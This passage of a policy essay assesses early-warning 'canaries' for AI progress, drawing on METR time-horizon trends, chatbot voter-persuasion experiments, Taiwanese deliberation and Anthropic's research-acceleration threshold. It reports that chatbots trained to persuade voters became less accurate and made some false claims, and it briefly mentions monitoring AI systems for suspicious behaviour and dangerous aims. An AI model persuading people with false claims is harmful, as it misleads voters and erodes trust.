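For variable binding, the second explanation has better support. Networks do bind variables, so grammar and mathematics did not arrive without it. But none of these studies shows that binding came first or that grammar depends on it, as the arrow from binding to grammar implies. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a network throughout its training to see which ability appears first, and by disabling the binding mechanism to see whether grammar fails.

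Even if the arrow from variable binding to grammar is right, it gave no usable warning. OpenAI's GPT-3 was writing fluent English in May 2020, but Feng and Steinhardt didn't publish their evidence of variable binding until October 2023. A regulator watching for variable binding would have learned of it more than three years after the grammar it was meant to predict. Measuring what a network can do is usually much quicker than finding out how it does it, so any canary that is an internal mechanism risks the same delay.

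The arrow from flexible memory to delayed rewards has some experimental support. Ecoffet and colleagues published *First Return, Then Explore* in February 2021, the same month as the canaries article. Their program kept an archive of promising situations in a game and returned to them before exploring further. It did much better than earlier methods on Atari games with rare rewards. Memory clearly mattered to this result, but the archive was stored outside the neural network.

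Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, also depend on the software used to run the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the benchmark's operator recorded that score with an adapter, and 62.7% with its standard software. The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, so memory may not explain the gap.

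This suggests that some form of memory helps with delayed rewards, but it does not have to be the kind the interviewees found missing. Engineers gave systems external records instead. A regulator who had defined the canary as learning in the weights would not have seen it yet.

### A dispute about the interviews

Soon after Cremer published her interview study in 2021, the writer Gwern Branwen objected in an online forum that all the interviews predated GPT-3 and that some of the quotations were already obsolete. He thought the pessimists would nevertheless repeat their views if someone interviewed them again. Cremer replied that no interviewee's position rested on a few papers, so a year of progress would not make the analysis irrelevant or settle the disagreement in one side's favor. She added that both sides relied partly on views that nobody could yet falsify. In 2023 another commenter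 wrote that AI had already overcome most of the barriers on her list, and gave grammar as an example.

Gwern was right about the language milestones, which became outdated fastest. His guess about the pessimists remains untested, because nobody seems to have interviewed them again. Cremer was right that one year would not end the disagreement, and continual learning and data efficiency remain open problems. Her point about unfalsifiable views raises a difficulty for the later canaries paper, because a milestone that no observation could confirm cannot serve as a warning. The 2023 commenter was right about grammar but too early on mathematics, where leading models still failed more than 98% of the FrontierMath problems in November 2024.

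### Milestone maps and trend lines

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different kind of warning sign, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds at a set rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

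Unlike the map of HLMI, a trend like this allows dated predictions that can be checked. Going from 50 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes just over three doublings, or about 23 months, so a reader in March 2025 could have expected day-long tasks around the start of 2027. The trend also predicted a horizon of about 90 minutes for August 2025, when METR measured GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes. The prediction was too low, but it was specific enough for people to notice the error within six months.

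The time horizon also has weaknesses. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the measure is of little use for tracking voter manipulation or progress in mathematics, and a 50% success rate is too low for many uses. The measure did not exist in 2021, so METR could trace the trend back to 2019 only in hindsight. Broader indices can hide differences between fields. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software, by 164 to 167.

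A map could, in principle, show which later abilities an advance makes possible, which a trend does not. The Riemann hypothesis shows why this would be useful. Williams quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Under Cremer and Whittlestone's rules, it would count as a canary only if experts could say which later abilities it makes possible, and they disagree about that. Williams points out that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. There was also little advance notice. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

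### Voter manipulation

In their voter-manipulation example, Cremer and Whittlestone assumed that language processing was the main obstacle to persuasive social bots. Sentiment analysis, which detects the attitude expressed in a text, might then be a canary, and regulators could monitor that research or restrict access to it. They interviewed no campaigners and drew no graph for this example, so it only illustrates how the method might work.

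Language processing has since improved greatly, and experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

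In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false.

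The illustration was broadly right that better language processing would produce persuasive bots, but sentiment analysis was a poor choice of canary. Companies were already using it widely in 2021, and the experiments suggest that persuasion depends more on giving plausible arguments than on reading a voter's mood. A regulator who restricted research on sentiment analysis would probably have missed the training methods that mattered more.

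The experiments also do not test whether voters stop talking once they notice a bot. Researchers recruited the participants and asked them to hold a conversation, whereas a voter on social media can leave. Few voters may ever have such a conversation. If 5% of the electorate each moved by 3.9 points, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.2 points. A shift in stated preference also may not change how someone votes.

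There is much less evidence about actual elections. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security examined the 2024 elections and found no firm evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed a result, partly because there was little data on how such material affects voters. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know who had talked to a bot and whether those people voted differently from similar people who had not.

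## Using warning signs in regulation and public debate

Cremer and Whittlestone want governments to use canaries to identify research that regulators should look at more closely and that the public should debate while people can still influence the outcome.

Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that regulators start with tools that collect and flag new publications about a canary and store them in a database. Forecasters could estimate on a public prediction platform when researchers will reach the canary. Other researchers could test the causal links that made it a canary, or study its likely effects on society. Governments could then set priorities. For example, if AI progressed rapidly on the tasks of one occupation, officials could begin planning for unemployment there before layoffs started.

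Most of these measures cost little, and none requires new laws. But a database of publications misses work that developers don't publish, and outside forecasters have little evidence to use if a company keeps its best models private.

### The case for involving the public

Cremer and Whittlestone's democratic argument starts from who controls AI. They say only a few governments, defence agencies and very large companies can afford ambitious research projects. Companies can lobby against rules they dislike, and defence agencies can classify their work. People whose interests have little weight at technology firms are likely to bear the harms. In a democracy those people should have a say, but they know much less than developers do about what is coming.

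Public attention and money for deliberation are limited, so publishing more information would not be enough. Somebody has to choose which developments are worth a citizens' jury. A canary helps with that choice and gives the participants something definite to discuss. The organisers can also invite the people most likely to be affected.

Cremer and Whittlestone add that public involvement can improve decisions. People who use a technology know things about it that its designers don't, they often learn the technical background quickly, and the errors of a varied group partly cancel out. They distinguish real participation from consultations that only legitimize a decision already made, and they admit that getting elected governments to act on the results is an unsolved problem. They would also let AI companies run such exercises, which seems unwise without outside supervision, since a company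 could choose a question that suits it and still ignore the results.

The argument works better for some canaries than for others. A jury could discuss persuasive political chatbots after a short briefing. It is less clear what a jury would decide about variable binding, one of the three canaries on the HLMI map. The organisers would have to explain what the ability might lead to, and the jury would then depend on the causal links that experts drew on the map.

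### Two examples from Taiwan

Cremer and Whittlestone point to Taiwan's "remarkable success" with open consultations on technology policy as evidence that public consultation can work. They cite a 2018 study of vTaiwan, a process that civic-technology volunteers and the government started in 2014. vTaiwan's best-known case concerned the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2015, taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and others used a program called Polis to vote on one another's statements. Polis groups people by how they vote and shows which statements have support across the groups. Participants broadly agreed that drivers should have professional licences and proper insurance, and the government wrote much of this into new rules in 2016.

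By 2018 vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues, and about 80% had led to some government action. But ministries had no duty to follow the results, the process depended on volunteers, and activity declined in later years. Audrey Tang, the minister most closely associated with vTaiwan, co-wrote the 2018 study, so it is not an independent evaluation. Uber was already operating in Taiwan when the consultation began, so the case shows that citizens can help settle a dispute over a technology they can see. Under the canaries proposal, they would have to judge one that does not exist yet, which is harder.

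A more recent Taiwanese exercise dealt with AI directly, though it too came after the harm had begun. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who, as a group, resembled the population. They met online in small groups to discuss how to protect the public from false information, including scam advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. A large majority wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring this. The assembly may not have caused the law, since fraud was already a major political issue, but it gave the government evidence of public support within months.

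### How much time a warning leaves

A public deliberation takes months to organise, and a law takes longer. The proposal therefore depends on lead time, which people were already disputing before the first canaries paper appeared. In his article of February 2020, Oren Etzioni named four canaries for human-level AI:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does who decides to learn to drive and then practises parking.
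- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people in general, and not only in limited conditions.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues.
- Limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He excluded the full Turing test, in which a person cannot tell a machine from a human, because he thought passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. He wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which red lines AI should not cross. Until then, he considered worry about superintelligence a distraction from existing problems such as discrimination in credit scoring.

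*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on an online forum, accepts most of the canaries but rejects Etzioni's conclusion that preparation can wait for them. Its author thought that human-level AI would probably be close once AI could formulate learning problems or do a doctor's whole job, and that preparing for it might take many years. The reply argues that, by Etzioni's reasoning, a government could wait for a local epidemic before funding its disease-control agency. It also accuses Etzioni of contradicting himself by saying that human-level AI would follow soon after the canaries. This is unfair, because Etzioni said only that they would mark turning points for the field. But his advice to wait depends on having ample time to prepare after the canaries appear, and he gave no reason to expect that.

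AI had already made progress on one of his canaries. A commenter on the reply pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2, released a year before the article, had raised language models' best score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. These schemas are short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to, and Etzioni had used one to show how little an AI assistant understood.

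AI has now clearly passed the limited Turing tests. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. This came close to the full test, which Etzioni had treated as a sign that human-level AI had arrived.

Progress toward self-driving cars and AI doctors has been partial. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only in areas it has prepared for. Google's medical system AMIE scored higher than primary-care doctors in simulated text consultations, but that is far short of taking over a doctor's job.

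Etzioni's canaries have therefore not all collapsed at once, and he was right that several years could pass after the first. But the off-switches and agreed red lines he expected in those years did not appear. Cremer and Whittlestone were more cautious, allowing that very rapid progress might follow some canaries. Etzioni's remaining canary, AI that formulates its own learning problems, comes closest to such a case, because AI that can decide what to learn and how could speed up the research that produces its successors.

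### Milestones towards automated AI research

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about the automation of AI research, and 20 of them considered it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people. Of the 25 they interviewed, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

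Milestones came up in 22 of the 25 interviews. Coding ability was the most common, with eight mentions, and several people tied it to METR's measure of task length. Demonstrations, such as an AI system training a small model almost unaided, had five mentions. Three mentions were of a large boost to researcher productivity, such as a tenfold one, and another three were of growth in productivity or of companies no longer needing researchers. Two people said it would itself be a sign if companies kept their best models internal. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies would do this, half expected them to and a fifth expected public release.

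One participant said the most useful thing would be to measure directly how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies. METR did roughly that a year later.

### What METR found at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

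The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025 and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

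This is good evidence that the interviewees chose relevant milestones, but it also shows how hard those milestones are to watch:

- **Coding ability.** METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Task length is less useful as a warning if evaluators struggle to measure the best models.
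- **Researcher productivity.** The relevant data is inside the companies. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.
- **Models kept internal.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of internal models.

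METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR, an outside organization, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study required each company's cooperation, so a regulator could not count on repeating it without a legal right of access.

The interviews could not have given much warning of the faster growth. They ended in September 2025, and METR dates the start of that growth to October. Field and colleagues published their study in March 2026, five months later.

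Faster AI research also shortens the lead time of every other canary that depends on it. Suppose experts expect 24 months between a canary and an event, and observers need three months to notice the canary. New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. A law that passed as soon as observers noticed the canary, with the same delay, would take effect 21 months after the canary appeared, three months before the event. If research doubled in speed when the canary appeared, the event would come after 12 months and the law would be nine months late.

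### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic set a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its policy for managing severe risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. Either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year achieves what would have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

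On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, not the direction of the company's research.

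Acting on expectations makes sense when measurements arrive late, and a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built the models that caused it. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged this delay in successive versions of a filing for its stock-market listing. In October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

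Anthropic could have sounded the alarm earlier. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from the report's numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so Anthropic could defend either answer, but it did not give the more alarming one until almost four months after July 15.

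Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The policy's plans for this situation include recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, doing ambitious security research and testing systematically whether models have dangerous aims. Anthropic must also report on its progress, and outsiders review the reports. Until February 2026 the company had a stricter rule. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would have stopped training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. An executive said that commitments by one company made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

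Anthropic made the decision without public involvement. People outside the company learned of it from a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement. In it, Anthropic does not say how much acceleration it expects, when, or from which models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. He has also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence, which would give elected representatives a role, but only after the company had decided.

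The warning worked in one respect, since Anthropic recognised it before observing the full effect in a current model. But it did not lead to public deliberation, which is the other half of Cremer and Whittlestone's proposal.

### Canaries, company thresholds and laws

A canary should warn people before a dangerous capability exists. A company's threshold usually marks the capability's arrival, or a point just before it, and determines which safeguards staff apply. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is partly both, because it can be met when the company expects the acceleration. The threshold improves on an argument Anthropic made earlier in 2026, in a risk report that overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR (2026) criticised the report for this in May.

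California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. California also requires developers to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could give officials some early information. But developers choose the thresholds in their frameworks, and neither law requires them to report when a specific capability is getting close.

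| Sign | Who defines it | When it comes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Experts and organisers | Before the event, by an unknown interval | Monitoring, regulation or public deliberation |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Anthropic | When AI doubles the pace of progress, or the company expects it to | Closer internal monitoring, more safety and security work, reports |
| Critical safety incident, SB 53 | California's legislature | After something has gone wrong | A report to the state within 15 days |
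| Critical safety incident, RAISE Act | New York's legislature | After something has gone wrong | A report to the state within 72 hours |

Legislators could add canaries to such laws without banning anything. They could require companies to tell a regulator, in confidence if necessary, how much AI is speeding up their research and how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones. This would suit many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed. Almost all of them favoured more transparency, but they were divided over red lines (limits that should trigger a major response), partly because a precise limit may no longer match the danger it stands for and a vague one is hard to enforce. Canaries have the same problem, but a badly chosen one does much less damage if it only requires companies to report something than if it triggers a ban.

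### The cost of false alarms

Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low bar for naming canaries, which is sensible if a false alarm costs only the money spent on monitoring. But a false alarm can make people less willing to respond next time. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false.

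An invented example shows how false alarms can change the best choice. Suppose experts have ten possible canaries, only one of which is real, and responding to it in time would prevent a loss of 50. Each public warning causes a loss of 1. If people always respond, warning about all ten is worth 50 − 10 = 40. If repeated false alarms reduce the chance of a response to 50%, the value falls to 25 − 10 = 15. Now suppose the experts warn only about the three most likely candidates, with a 60% chance that the real one is among them and a 90% chance that people respond. The value is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 50 − 3 = 24, so the shorter list is better even though it has a 40% chance of missing the real canary.

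Cremer and Whittlestone's premise that public attention is limited supports a higher bar for public warnings. A regulator can monitor thirty research areas and drop the ones that lead nowhere, but it cannot convene a citizens' jury for each. It would make sense to use the low bar for monitoring and to ask for stronger evidence, such as a tested arrow in the causal graph or measured progress, before calling on the public.

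### Who chooses the event

Somebody must first choose the event to watch for. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that people affected by technology could help identify the first areas of concern, which experts would then study with the method. Different groups would choose different events. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed would probably choose the automation of AI research. Residents of a town that depends on call centres might choose the loss of those jobs, in which case experts would have to monitor speech technology and how companies buy it.

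Citizens may not think of events they have never heard of, while experts may overlook events that would not affect them. The organisers could ask a citizens' panel for its main concerns, have experts add possibilities the panel had missed, and let the panel set the final priorities. This would involve the public before the experts draw their causal graphs, so its choice could still change what they look for.
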